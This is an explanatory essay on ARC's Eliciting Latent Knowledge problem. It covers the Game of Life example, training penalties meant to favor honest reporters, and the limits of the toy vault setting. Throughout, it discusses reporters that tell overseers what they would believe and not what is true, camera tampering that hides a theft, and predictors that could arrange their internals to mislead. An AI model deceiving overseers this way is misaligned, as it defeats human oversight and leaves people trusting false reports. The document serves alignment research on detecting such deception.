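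One reader objected that every penalty on bad reporters also has a drawback, and asked why it was better to push the reporter away from human simulation than to push the predictor away from strange concepts. The reply was that the reporter is supposed to need much less compute to train than the predictor. If it needs 10 percent as much, doubling that adds only another 10 percent, whereas restricting the predictor's concepts could rule out whatever made its reasoning efficient. This reply assumes that reporters need little compute and that unfamiliar concepts are much more efficient, but ARC had no evidence for either assumption.

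Another objection is that the extra term might reward a network for acquiring neurons that look interesting to investigators but play no part in its forecasts. The developers would have to require that the network use the recognizable neurons to make its forecasts, and ARC knew of no definition that would ensure this. To answer the worry that the extra term would reduce performance, they would also have to show that for any incomprehensible model there is a comprehensible one that performs as well.

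## The Game of Life version and the effect of a very large predictor

Nobody can define a robber exactly, so it is hard to say how long a direct translator for the vault would be or how much computing it would need. An appendix to ARC's report therefore moves the problem to Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world where both reporters fit into a few lines of code. The two reporters give identical answers in training, but if the honest one were always shorter or faster, developers could make training favor it by penalizing length or computing time.

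### A world of cells

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Some patterns last. A 2-by-2 square of live cells never changes, and the glider, a pattern of five live cells, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps.

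Humans in ARC's example can't see individual cells. They see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they have put together a list of objects from these counts.

| Object | Live cells | Usual behavior | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Collisions between objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
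| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays to it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays to it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active decays to it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

D is the glider. Humans recognize a glider when five extra live cells pass from one block to the next, which is infrequent because a glider takes 4,000 steps to cross a block. They label anything they can't identify "Active" or "Stable". They know nothing about the rules for cells, and they think an object is very unlikely to depart from its usual behavior.

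The predictor has learned the rules. It rules out every history of the grid that doesn't fit the counts so far, then uses the probabilities of the remaining histories to predict later counts. No computer could list all the histories, since a single block has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible arrangements, but the example only has to state exactly what the predictor computes.

### Both reporters as programs

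Suppose every question asks for the probability that some object $X$ is at location $\ell$ at time $t$. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern that corresponds to $X$. It then checks each of the predictor's histories for that pattern at $\ell$ and $t$, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it there.

The human simulator also goes through the predictor's histories, but it uses each one only to compute the counts that humans would see. From those counts it infers what objects are present, as a human would: it starts from the human's expectations about objects and discards every story about them that doesn't fit the counts. (ARC's pseudocode starts this step from the predictor's expectations, evidently by mistake.) In symbols, with $g$ for a history of the grid and $o$ for the counts so far,

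$$\text{Direct} = \sum_{g} P_{\text{AI}}(g \mid o)\,\big[g \text{ has the pattern for } X \text{ at } \ell, t\big],$$

$$\text{Simulated} = \sum_{g} P_{\text{AI}}(g \mid o)\; P_{\text{H}}\big(X \text{ at } \ell, t \mid \text{counts}(g)\big).$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier version of the example, includes a case in which the answers differ. Its humans see even coarser counts and distinguish only gliders, still life and "soup" (cells in constant turmoil). They surround an important glider with thick walls of still life. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell count to look like that of still life.

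Suppose the predictor gives this a probability of 0.7, the counts are the same either way, and humans who see such counts put the probability of soup at 0.001. When asked whether the wall is soup, the direct translator answers 0.7, while the human simulator answers 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.001. Nobody has shown a soup that behaves like this, but the rules of the game don't obviously forbid one.

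### Which program is shorter

ARC assumes that counting cells and checking a history for a pattern both take very little code. The comparison then depends on what each program has to store. The direct translator has to store a cell pattern for each object, while the human simulator has to store the rules for how the objects behave.

For small objects the direct translator is shorter. A glider fits into a 3-by-3 box, so nine bits are enough to record its pattern. A rule for D has to give the glider's size (4 bits for a number up to 9), direction (3 bits), speed and frequency (say 8 bits each). That makes 23 bits, and the human simulator also needs the rules for collisions and for all the other objects before it can infer much.

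Now suppose that what humans call D is an irregular pattern that fills a box 10,000 cells on a side. Writing out the pattern cell by cell takes 100 million bits. The rule of behavior takes only 46 bits, and it has grown only because the larger size now takes 27 bits to write. This is a small example of ARC's argument that the human simulator can become the shorter program for large enough objects, because the description of a pattern grows in proportion to the number of cells while a rule of behavior grows more slowly.

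The argument doesn't hold for every large pattern. A grid of 2-by-2 squares spaced two cells apart could fill the same box, and one sentence would describe it completely. Most arrangements can't be described so briefly. Fewer than one in 1,000 has a description that saves more than 10 bits, because there are too few shorter descriptions. But most arrangements also fall apart within a few steps, and those that hold together well enough for humans to name them may be more regular than average.

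A more general objection is that the translator could store the instruction "find the smallest pattern that has this many live cells and moves like this" instead of the pattern itself. This instruction is barely longer than the human's own rule. If only length counted, the direct translator would never have to be much longer than the human simulator, however large the objects became.

Running that instruction could require an enormous search. A search would find the glider at once, because it is one of only 512 arrangements of a 3-by-3 box. But a 10-by-10 box has about $10^{30}$ arrangements, and for the box 10,000 cells on a side, the number of arrangements has about 30 million digits. The search might also stop at the wrong pattern. "Four live cells that stay still" fits both the 2-by-2 square and four cells arranged around an empty one, so the translator would need extra bits to specify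 which one is A.

ARC's claim about growth is therefore wrong for programs that may run forever, and much more plausible for programs that have to finish. Trained networks have to finish. The complexity penalty in ARC's pseudocode is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, and a network with a fixed number of layers can't try $10^{30}$ patterns before it answers.

ARC also has a version of the search idea. If the predictor models the world in terms of quarks, a reporter could define a diamond as whichever arrangement of quarks is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly, and an optimizer could complete the definition. A few such facts might be enough to identify diamonds, while a human simulator has to contain everything a human knows about them. But the definition "whatever a human would think is a diamond" also fits those facts. The search would therefore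 have to exclude human simulators from the start, and ARC didn't know whether any simple restriction would do that.

### Penalizing length

For the vault, a penalty on complexity looks promising at first, because the human simulator has to model how people think about the whole world, whereas the direct translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor's net. Developers could even train a separate reporter just to report where the diamonds are. The translator would then need very few concepts, but the simulator would still need most of the human's model.

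The breaker replies by making the predictor's net very large. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor models the room as rigid bodies, longer if it models molecules, and longer still for atoms and then fields. The human's model stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator becomes the shorter reporter, even for one narrow question. Christiano and colleagues concede that this series couldn't go on indefinitely, since the physical world has finite complexity, but they think other mismatches between concepts could have the same effect.

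*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* assumes that the network has to learn the human's model anyway to understand the questions, so simulating a human takes only a few extra bits. This favors the human simulator even more than ARC's later version does. The later version counts the entire human model toward the simulator's complexity, and training can still favor the simulator. This makes it a stronger counterexample, because it also covers predictors that contain no model of people.

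Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) contest proposed a series of gradually stronger predictors, starting with a small one, each with a reporter adapted from the previous one, in the hope that small adjustments would keep an honest reporter honest. ARC replied with the example of a predictor that has two ways of forecasting the Game of Life, one that tracks cells and one that tracks gliders, with no obvious intermediate between them. A predictor that has always used one method might begin to mix in forecasts from the other at a very low weight. The reporter would then immediately need a complete second translation. If that translation is longer than a human simulator, training would favor keeping the old translation and adding the simulator for the second method.

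A huge net can have a very short description. The rules of the Game of Life fit into three sentences, however large the grid. This makes it easy for a bad reporter to get around the penalty on working with many different predictors. To test whether it is attached to the right predictor, the reporter has to store that predictor's description, and three rules take up almost no space. A predictor of the real world would also have to describe the world's starting conditions, including all the people in it, and that description can't be short. ARC doubted that this would be enough to make the proposal work but considered the question open.

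### Penalizing computation

The human simulator has to find a good explanation for all the footage before it can answer even one question. The direct translator only has to look up something the predictor has already inferred, so a penalty on computing time would seem to favor the direct translator.

Lookup also comes to require a lot of computation, however. In the Game of Life, finding the large version of D means comparing 100 million cells in every history that the predictor considers. ARC argues that the computation needed for human inference grows more slowly, but this depends on assuming that the humans' counts become coarser as their objects become larger. If the blocks stayed at 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the large D would cover 100 of them and a D twice as wide and tall would cover 400, so the number of counts would grow in proportion to the number of cells. ARC also assumes that obtaining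 the counts takes little computation. But counting the live cells in a block means visiting every cell, as matching a pattern does, so the assumption is fair only if the predictor has already produced the counts for its own forecast and the simulator can read them.

A lookup also doesn't always have to visit every cell. If anything that might be mistaken for the large D differed from it in at least a tenth of the cells, checking 100 randomly chosen cells would miss the difference only about one time in 38,000. This shortcut fails where a single wrong cell matters. It also fails in the setting ARC describes for its contest, where the predictor's net is arbitrarily large and individual nodes of the human's net depend on a constant fraction of it. Suppose the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes, a size that Christiano and colleagues mention, and a question depends on 1 percent of them. The direct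 translator then has to look at 100 billion nodes, while a human simulator that always needs a billion operations takes a hundredth as much computation.

The weak point of this counterexample is the assumption that the amount of computation the simulator needs stays fixed. If 40 independent yes-or-no causes in the human's net could lie behind the footage, exact inference by listing every combination would take about 1.1 trillion checks, more than the translator's 100 billion lookups. But if a sensible search through a million combinations gives equally good answers on every training question, the simulator needs less computation than the translator.

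Developers who want to use this penalty need training questions that are very hard for someone who sees only the footage and easy for someone who knows what happened. Decrypting a message is hard enough, but the predictor may be unable to do it either, and then the direct translator gains nothing. Christiano and colleagues had no method for producing suitable questions but couldn't rule one out. Of the penalties on length, computation and late-computed variables, this is the one they considered unrefuted. In its contest rules, ARC assumed that a human questioner can't think of questions that force hard inference, but allowed that an entrant might find a trick for generating them.

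Christiano and colleagues would be happy if the fastest reporter merely contained a direct translator as a component, even if the reporter itself weren't always honest. They think it might be possible to extract the translator and use it alone.

Comparing the reporter's answers across many nights might increase the computation the simulator needs. In ARC's example, a robber tries to take the diamond, and the building stops him 1 percent of the time. Some plans have a harmless-looking property, such as repeated access to one location in memory, that gives a 49 percent chance of corrupting the camera so that everything looks fine. Humans who notice the property put that chance at 1 percent.

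With such plans the diamond looks safe on about half of all nights. For each of those nights, the human simulator treats tampering and a successful defense as equally good explanations, so each gets a probability of about 25 percent across all nights. Two independent events with those probabilities would coincide on about 6 percent of nights, but the simulator gives the combination less than 1 percent, because either event alone explains why the diamond looks safe. The direct translator gives tampering 49 percent, a successful defense 1 percent, and both together about half a percent, as expected for independent events. A human could notice and penalize the simulator's odd correlation without understanding anything about memory.

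To hide the correlation, a bad reporter has to know which way humans are wrong about the property, and the obvious way to find out is to run the enormous predictor several times. ARC's breaker suggests a method that takes less computation: if the predictor's net is $10^{12}$ times the size of the human's, a model only twice the size of the human's might be enough to reveal the error. ARC called its general argument against such checks far from watertight, and thought some check might still make an honest reporter much faster than a bad one.

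### Penalizing late-computed variables

The direct translator can also answer earlier than the human simulator. It depends on facts about the room that the predictor computes on the way to the predicted footage, whereas the human simulator depends on the footage itself, which the predictor computes last. ARC proposes letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. The penalty also has to include the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and repeat the predictor's work without penalty.

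Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and hours later the screen rips. The honest reporter can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The human simulator has to wait for the end of the footage, because what a viewer will believe depends on whether the screen holds.

The counterexample is a more cautious robber. He first tampers with the camera so that it will show a diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has tampered with the camera, the owners certainly won't believe the diamond was stolen, though it is still uncertain whether it will be.

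A reporter under pressure to answer early will look for any argument that settles the question. The honest one says "yes" when it finds an argument that the diamond will be in the room. A dishonest one can say "yes" when it finds an argument that the diamond will be in the room or that the owners will think so. Whatever satisfies the first test also satisfies the second, so on such nights the dishonest reporter never has to wait longer. In this invented example, the predictor works through a night in 100 stages:

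| Night | Honest reporter | Reporter with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the robber secures the camera at stage 20, and a guard stops him at stage 60 | "Yes" at stage 60 | "Yes" at stage 20 |
| Later: the robber secures the camera at stage 20, and takes the diamond at stage 60 | "No" at stage 60 | "Yes" at stage 20 |

On the training night the owners see a diamond and correctly label it present. Both reporters match the label, but the one with the shortcut incurs a smaller penalty, so a few such nights are enough for training to select it. This kind of tampering may not require a robber, since the SmartVault's search could settle on it because it leads the reporter to answer "yes".

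Several contest entries changed the details of this penalty, with some penalizing the reporter for the number of variables it read, or for reading variables from which another model could reconstruct the footage. The Alignment Research Center found almost the same counterexample, since a smaller or less revealing set of variables may sometimes be enough to predict what people will believe but not what is true. Other entries fixed a small set of variables for the reporter to read for each question. That could work in the Game of Life, where a fact about one location at one time depends on a known group of cells. It fails with a predictor that keeps a running list of claims about the world, because nobody can say in advance where on the list a given fact will appear. Giving each reporter a random selection of variables doesn't help if human simulators need far fewer variables than translators,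 because nearly every selection big enough for a translator will then be enough for a simulator too.

ARC would still use these penalties if it had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice. It would train many reporters, with different data and different combinations of penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that imitates people won't raise an alarm that people wouldn't raise, so even one alarm deserves attention. This reasoning fails if the training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the rest.

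### Finding the glider without its pattern

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses the same world and tries to locate an object inside the predictor by asking what explains a correlation between two sensors. The sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1 percent of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of steps, but it does so on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often. Scientists who know nothing about cells guess that an object travels from one sensor to the other, and they train a predictor on the readings. Internally, the predictor fills a grid at random, with a tenth of the cells alive, and runs the Game of Life's rules.

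An argument that treats every cell as independent predicts no correlation. Adding a chain of events improves it: the five cells of a glider appear by chance, nothing gets in the way, and the glider crosses A and then B. This gives a rate of about 0.004 percent, which is still too low but 40 times the rate for coincidences. One checks whether those events happened in the predictor's simulation to decide whether a glider caused a new pair of readings. The scientists don't need to know the pattern beforehand, because the explanation contains it.

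ARC first hoped to use the simplest explanation that covers most of the correlation in the training data, which would leave out causes too rare to be worth describing. It judged this better than its other ways of penalizing reporters but didn't think it would always work. Instead, it considered checking whether some explanation of the training data fails to cover the new case, and flagging the case as a possible anomaly if so. But this might also flag a real glider from an unusual source, such as a pattern that repeatedly emits gliders. ARC had an idea for avoiding this but wasn't sure it would work.

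This approach also changes what the translator should look for. In the example of the strawberry on the plate, ARC now wants it to find whatever in the model normally makes a strawberry's properties occur together, so even an atom-for-atom copy wouldn't count. The earlier target, "the smallest pattern that behaves like this," would include anything with the right behavior.

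## What the toy setting assumes, and ARC's defence of it

The breaker chooses how large the predictor is and how strange its concepts are, and most of the counterexamples so far depend on those choices. Other features of the vault stay the same in every round of the game. This keeps the arguments simple, but each feature encourages an intuition that could be wrong for a trained network.

### Knowledge in separate variables

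In a Bayes net, everything the predictor knows about the room is stored in nodes, each with a value that could be printed out. An honest reporter therefore seems to need only a correct dictionary for translating those values into human terms. This model is too simple even for human knowledge. Christiano and colleagues point out that a realistic human net couldn't use a single node for the diamond's location, because there isn't always exactly one diamond. They expect a trained predictor to be messier still. It might rely on rules of thumb, use different models for different situations, and do some deductive reasoning or learning of its own.

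If a single neuron tracked the diamond, researchers could look for it by hand or penalize reporters that read many neurons. They might still mistakenly pick a neuron that tracks whether a human thinks there is a diamond, although its connections to other neurons could reveal the mistake. ARC considers the problem hard when the diamond corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, and hardest when that function is more complicated than the predictor itself. A reporter that complicated can itself contain the structure researchers are looking for, whether or not the predictor does.

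Some contest entries worked only for a particular kind of variable. One approach penalized a reporter for changing its answer a lot when the predictor's state changed only a little. It relied on the jump in a human simulator's answers between a slightly botched trick and a perfect one.

If the predictor's variables were positions and speeds, penalizing reporters whose answers jump when those variables change slightly might favor honesty. The Alignment Research Center replied with the example of a predictor that stores sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the stored text but can reverse what it describes, so the honest reporter's answers jump more than a dishonest reporter's.

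Another objection is that ARC's assumptions are in tension. ARC allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien, yet assumes that it knows about the diamond and finds this knowledge useful, so something in the predictor must correspond to the human concept. According to the objection, without that overlap nothing would distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, and defining an honest reporter would require all of the predictor's own knowledge.

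This seems right, but it follows almost directly from ARC's decision to count only failures in which the predictor knows better. A stronger version, that people and the predictor must use the concept for roughly the same reasons, is doubtful. One person could follow a footballer with a tracking device, which works because he moves continuously, while another follows him through news of his matches and his family. Both know where he is, but a method that finds "his location" in one person's reasoning might not find it in the other's.

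### Working out the scene first

Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that a real predictor need not be divided into two stages. Their diagram still suggests that the predictor computes all the facts about the room before it starts generating the picture, so a reporter attached between the two stages could read the facts without the picture.

The penalty on late-computed variables also depends on the predictor computing events roughly in the order they happen. A network could instead predict the final frame first, because nearly every plan it is given ends with a diamond in view, and then fill in the earlier events. It could also compute the theft and the picture in the same layers.

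*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how time differs for language models. The order of words in a document isn't the order of events in the world, so the model must also estimate the date the text was collected, which is hidden from it. It is unclear whether a model trained only on past text can predict later text.

Dropping the two-stage assumption mostly makes the builder's job harder. The direct translator may no longer have a convenient place in the predictor to read from, while the human simulator needs only the footage, which the predictor still supplies however it computes it.

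### One human net and no mistakes

ARC gives all the humans the same net, so there is one definite human answer for a bad reporter to copy. Real labelers know different things and don't always think equally hard. ARC would have each person label the cases she understands, and treat "the human's net" as an informal combination of everyone's knowledge. The human simulator then imitates this combination. Predicting several people might make the simulator a longer program, but it would still miss any tampering that depends on a fact none of them knows.

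People don't reason with Bayes nets either, and they learn in more complicated ways than by swapping one net for another. Under the rules of ARC's game, a builder who thinks the model leaves out an important feature of human learning can demand a test case that includes it. Outside the game, ARC would collect labels from people likely to make different mistakes, and keep some labels out of the predictor's training data so that the predictor couldn't reliably predict what the evaluators could detect.

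Assuming that labels contain no errors helps the builder more than it may seem to. Christiano and colleagues think people could perhaps reduce the error rate to one in a billion with enough paranoia, but they worry about the resources needed to be that careful with every label.

The reporter can be trained with fewer labels if it shares parameters with the predictor, but the predictor already contains a good model of what people say, so sharing might itself favor the human simulator. ELK is also hardest when the honest reporter is complicated, and a complicated reporter may need many labels. A sophisticated AI asked to point out possible mistakes might be able to make a person doubt anything, though Christiano and colleagues hope that methods such as debate would prevent that.

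### A predictor without aims

The vault's predictor only forecasts. It doesn't adjust its forecasts to bring about an outcome, so we can attribute every dishonest answer to the reporter. Hubinger and colleagues call such a predictor myopic, meaning that it makes each forecast as good as it can and never chooses one to make later forecasts easier. A predictor that wasn't myopic might forecast at eight o'clock that the camera will fail, because a black screen is easy to forecast for the rest of the night.

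Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is probably the easiest goal to give a model because it is so simple. But they say that if all we know about a model is that its developers trained it to predict, it could do anything on unfamiliar inputs.

A polemical forum post, *elk shaving*, asks how trusting the reporter's answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive you in general. They differ in the toy setting because the predictor isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the owners need to trust only that training has produced a reporter that correctly translates the predictor's variables into answers. A good argument about the training method could justify that trust. If the predictor had aims of its own, it might arrange its variables to mislead whoever read them, and the objection would be much harder to answer.

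### Learning inside the predictor

Gradient descent might also produce a predictor that does some learning or planning of its own. ARC calls this learned optimization, and tentatively regards it as the other main difficulty of ELK besides ontology identification. Inference in a Bayes net is already a kind of optimization, so ARC uses the term only for cases in which the process inside the predictor raises the ELK problem again.

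Suppose the predictor comes across an unfamiliar lock and, during a single forecast, trains a small net to simulate it quickly. The small net might contain the fact that the lock is about to open. Its variables could be different every night, so the main reporter can't learn a fixed translation for them and has to build an inner reporter each time.

An honest reporter would build its inner reporter by whatever method solved ELK for the outer one. A dishonest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call a meta-human-simulator, would train its inner reporter to answer as a human would. Both could match the human labels, and it isn't clear why training would produce the honest one, which requires extra work.

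In their other example, the predictor plans what to write on a scratchpad to forecast well. It may use one model of the world to make the plan, then use the scratchpad to run an algorithm that acquires its own knowledge. The developers would then have at least two places to search for what the predictor knows.

Christiano and colleagues have three preliminary ideas. Developers could train a model to locate the inner learner and show it to humans, who would apply ELK to it directly. They could require the predictor to supply evidence for an answer, for example that it came from the fastest function that answers a wide range of questions well. Or they could do nothing about the inner learner and hope that solving ELK for the predictor also encourages a solution there.

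They don't find this last hope particularly plausible for any of the methods they considered. For instance, finding an inner reporter takes far more computation than using it to answer a question, so the penalty on late-computed variables needn't carry over. A powerful model that reasons about how to get a low loss may also recognize inputs that could never occur in training and behave quite differently on them.

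Christiano and colleagues can't say whether ontology identification makes up 50 percent of the remaining difficulty or 5 percent. They treat it as the base case, and they can't judge their ideas about learned optimization until they understand it clearly. They are also skeptical of research that assumes one difficulty is solved in order to study the other, because both lines of research might miss the same important problems.

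At the low end of the range, 5 percent, a complete solution for every Bayes net would leave nearly all the work undone. Christiano and colleagues expected that their best methods would almost certainly break down for large enough models with learned optimization. Christiano had started from the more ominous case, in which gradient descent produces a capable agent with goals, and became interested in ontology identification because it blocked his approach to that case. He and his colleagues did not choose the simple predictor out of a belief that goal-directed ones were unlikely.

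### A camera and its alternatives

The predictor learns from a camera, so its training rewards it only for predicting the footage correctly, which makes tampering the obvious danger. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a language model has a camera too, even though the toy setting may suggest that the problem is confined to video. Its camera is the whole process that turns events into training text, in which people write things on the internet and programs collect the text, filter it and split it into the units the model predicts. Christiano and colleagues say that the ELK problem can be stated in almost the same words for any system trained by gradient descent with acquired knowledge that lowers its loss.

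A good predictor has to model more than the camera sees, since something elsewhere in the building could affect the picture later. But Hubinger and colleagues expect diminishing returns from modelling more of the world, at least for language models. A language model would probably represent the surroundings of a text's author in detail and distant events only roughly. By the same reasoning, a video predictor might model very little about parts of the vault that rarely affect the footage.

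Developers can't train a predictor on "the world" without some sensor or person to supply the data, but they can vary the sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines several ways to do this. The simplest is to keep footage from a second set of cameras out of the predictor's training data and show it to the labelers. The paper's objection is that the AI may work out where these cameras are, and a human simulator could then predict their footage as well.

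Another proposal is to install different sensors on different occasions and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. The labelers could then ask for readings from sensors that nobody has installed. But every description in the training data came with a real sensor. If the model knows that a described sensor doesn't exist, it may predict what the dataset would contain if someone had typed in that description. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, it is still predicting what its "camera" records, and that camera includes the people who collect the data. Even a correct prediction of what the sensor would have shown might be useless, because if the sensor had existed, the AI might have found it and tampered with it too.

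A third proposal asks an AI to design an experiment that would expose any tampering, and treats a vault as suspicious if a short experiment is enough. But an experiment can also do the tampering itself. Suppose that tampering which takes $10N + 100$ steps can be undone and exposed in $N$ steps. A simple attempt of 200 steps then takes 10 steps to expose, and one of 3,100 steps takes 300. In an untouched vault, an experiment could produce suspicious evidence with 200 steps of new tampering. The vault with 3,100 steps of tampering would therefore look safer than the untouched one.

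### Predictors that don't choose plans

Hubinger and colleagues agree that a predictor used directly for planning would probably need some form of ELK. But they object that planning is only one possible use, and ask which other uses of a good predictor would be both safe and competitive even if nobody could read its latent knowledge.

They propose conditioning the predictor on an observation to see what it predicts will follow. For example, we could give a language model the record of a researcher starting a project and ask for her results a year later. To answer, the model has to infer what happens in between, including many things that never appear in the text. Inference can also run back in time. If we learn that people will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that it was probably there yesterday.

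This avoids a search over plans for fooling the camera, but Hubinger and colleagues stress that one can condition only on what the camera shows, not on whether the diamond is in the vault. In the numerical example, the predictor's probability that the diamond was present under plan $x$ was only 14 percent, even given a video that showed a diamond. Anyone who conditioned on that video to learn about a world in which the diamond was safe would mostly learn about worlds in which it was gone.

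The approach also has dangers that the vault example doesn't include. A model asked to predict excellent future research might predict the work of another AI, possibly a malign one, without the user realizing it. Hubinger and colleagues would try to choose conditions under which humans are the likely authors. Their argument limits what the vault example shows, since a predictor needn't be part of a planning machine, but the tampering plans are no safer for people who do build such a machine.

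### Plain facts and obscure arguments

The hidden facts in the vault seem easy to understand. If someone told the owners that a screen was in front of the camera, they would understand at once. One reader of ARC's report therefore asked why two AIs couldn't settle the matter by debate, with one arguing for the building's plan and the other against it. A known weakness of such debates is that one side can make an argument too tangled for anyone to find the flaw. The reader suggested that the human could disbelieve any argument she couldn't follow.

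ARC replied that even a simple fact may have no simple proof. The predictor's net might forecast well even if no one can explain why. To persuade a human that the diamond is gone, a debater would have to show that the net describes reality well and that it implies a theft. If there is no short way to show this, a human who rejects every argument she can't follow will reject some correct ones.

Suppose the net has 60 yes-or-no variables, which give about $10^{18}$ possible worlds. The probability that the diamond is present is a single number, which the owner can read easily but can't check by adding up that many worlds. A false number would look just as simple. An honest reporter has to give her the number that the predictor's inference produces, not a plausible invention. This difficulty doesn't show up in the three-variable vault, because anyone can check its six worlds by hand.

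### Why ARC accepts so simple a test case

Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that works no matter how the predictor reasons, so a test case only has to be possible, even if it's unlikely. They use Bayes nets as a test case without claiming that trained predictors are Bayes nets. Bayes nets involve no contradiction and break no physical law, and they seem a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world some of the time.

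Christiano and colleagues also think it would be strange for a strategy to succeed with realistic predictors but fail in this simple world. We can describe an honest reporter for a Bayes net, and nothing about Bayes nets seems to force a reporter to lie. A realistic predictor would probably use something like Bayes-net inference alongside other methods. If it did, a solution would have to handle this difficulty as well as any new ones. In a messy network, the problem might appear only at a larger size. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work for messy networks with up to a trillion, because most of a messy network's parameters don't belong to one big model. But they think messiness is more likely to make honesty harder than easier.

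Finally, the failures don't seem to depend on Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues say that their arguments extend immediately to richer probabilistic models, though they are less sure about models that aren't probabilistic. An earlier version of their report covered other cases, none of which changed the situation qualitatively. One was a predictor that makes deductions in propositional logic. It might store "if command 7 runs, the recorder starts" and "command 7 runs", and deduce that the recorder starts. A direct translator would have to connect these symbols to what they refer to, while a human simulator would again need only the footage and a model of the human.

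The published report doesn't work through the case of propositional logic, so readers have to trust ARC's claim about it. Friedl and colleagues' theorem provides some independent support. It defines agents by their behavior, so the link between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator doesn't depend on how either computes its answers.

ARC also has practical reasons for working this way. It fears that a strategy suited to AI of roughly human ability could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to find another. Researchers can also test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. *elk shaving* mocks this second reason, arguing that the worst-case game is exciting because it lets people feel they are making progress. ARC would answer that players must be able to make their strategies and counterexamples precise, and that it counts an idea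 as a failure when they can't. This requirement protects against vagueness, but it doesn't ensure that a precise counterexample resembles anything a developer will build.

### From the toy to practice

ARC's remark about strangeness is persuasive about whether an honest reporter exists, but the counterexamples are about which reporter training selects. The selection can depend on contingent facts, such as how long the translation is compared with a model of a person, or which functions gradient descent learns first. It would not be strange if a strategy failed for a Bayes net with an enormous translation but worked for a real network with a short one.

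The breaker's worlds can also be very unusual. One proposal was to detect hidden tampering by its resemblance to plans whose tampering is visible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered with an AI that first installs a device tied to a mathematical fingerprint of the AI's next 50,000 actions. If the AI changes any of them, the device cuts the power to its motors. A nearby plan then produces no visible or hidden tampering, so there is nothing to compare. This example shows that the proposal can't guarantee detection, but gives very little indication of how often it would fail. ARC says it claims only that such failures are possible. It thinks estimating their probability would also be interesting, but doesn't attempt it.

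Somebody deciding whether to use a strategy needs to estimate how likely it is to fail. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the predictor resembles the test case in the ways that matter, and a 40 percent chance that training would then produce a human simulator. That gives a 12 percent chance of failure by this route. ARC only needs both numbers to be above zero, and the toy setting doesn't provide an estimate of either. The counterexample still helps her see what to measure, such as how complicated the translation is in her network.

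Christiano and colleagues recognize that optimists about AI alignment can accept all of this. Some expect honest answers to generalize well in practice, even in very capable systems. Others expect the problem to arise only with superintelligent AI, and hope weaker systems will have helped solve it by then. Worst-case failures don't refute either view. The worst-case standard may also be impossible to meet. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. If none exists, every strategy eventually fails the test, so failing it doesn't distinguish a promising strategy from a hopeless one.

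A strategy that works in the toy setting may not work on real predictors, because it can exploit a feature they lack. One contest entry proposed altering the predictor's state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, rerunning the later computation, and checking how the other answers changed. The Alignment Research Center noted that this makes most sense if the predictor is literally doing inference in a Bayes net. In a network without clear causes and effects among its variables, it may be hard to say what one has altered.

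After a success, ARC would therefore try other simple models, then search for the worst model it could find, and eventually run experiments. The value of a success would depend on the reason for it. A penalty that worked because the honest reporter could reuse the predictor's conclusions might carry over to many kinds of network, but one that worked because each node stood for a point in space probably wouldn't.

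## Whether trained neural networks contain anything like these nets

A Bayes net keeps the predictor's knowledge in separate variables, but a trained network may not. ARC thought that a predictor might reason at a lower level than people do, at a higher level, or, worst of all, in a disordered way with no abstractions that people could recognize. When ARC published its report, there was little evidence about which was most likely. There is more now, but most of it comes from small networks or language models, and little comes from systems that resemble the SmartVault.

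### ARC's neural version

In ARC's variational autoencoder, a vector of numbers $z$ takes the place of the net's nodes. The standard way to train such a network is to maximize a lower bound on the log-probability of the later footage $v$, given the early footage $u$ and the actions $a$:

$$\log p(v \mid u, a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid u, a, v)}\big[\log p(v \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid u, a, v)\,\|\,p(z \mid u, a)\big).$$

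Here $p(z \mid u, a)$ is the network's prediction of $z$ before it receives $v$, and $q$ is its estimate afterward. The first term is high when the network can rebuild the footage from $z$. The second term is a divergence that measures how far $q$ departs from $p$, and it stops the network from copying the video into $z$.

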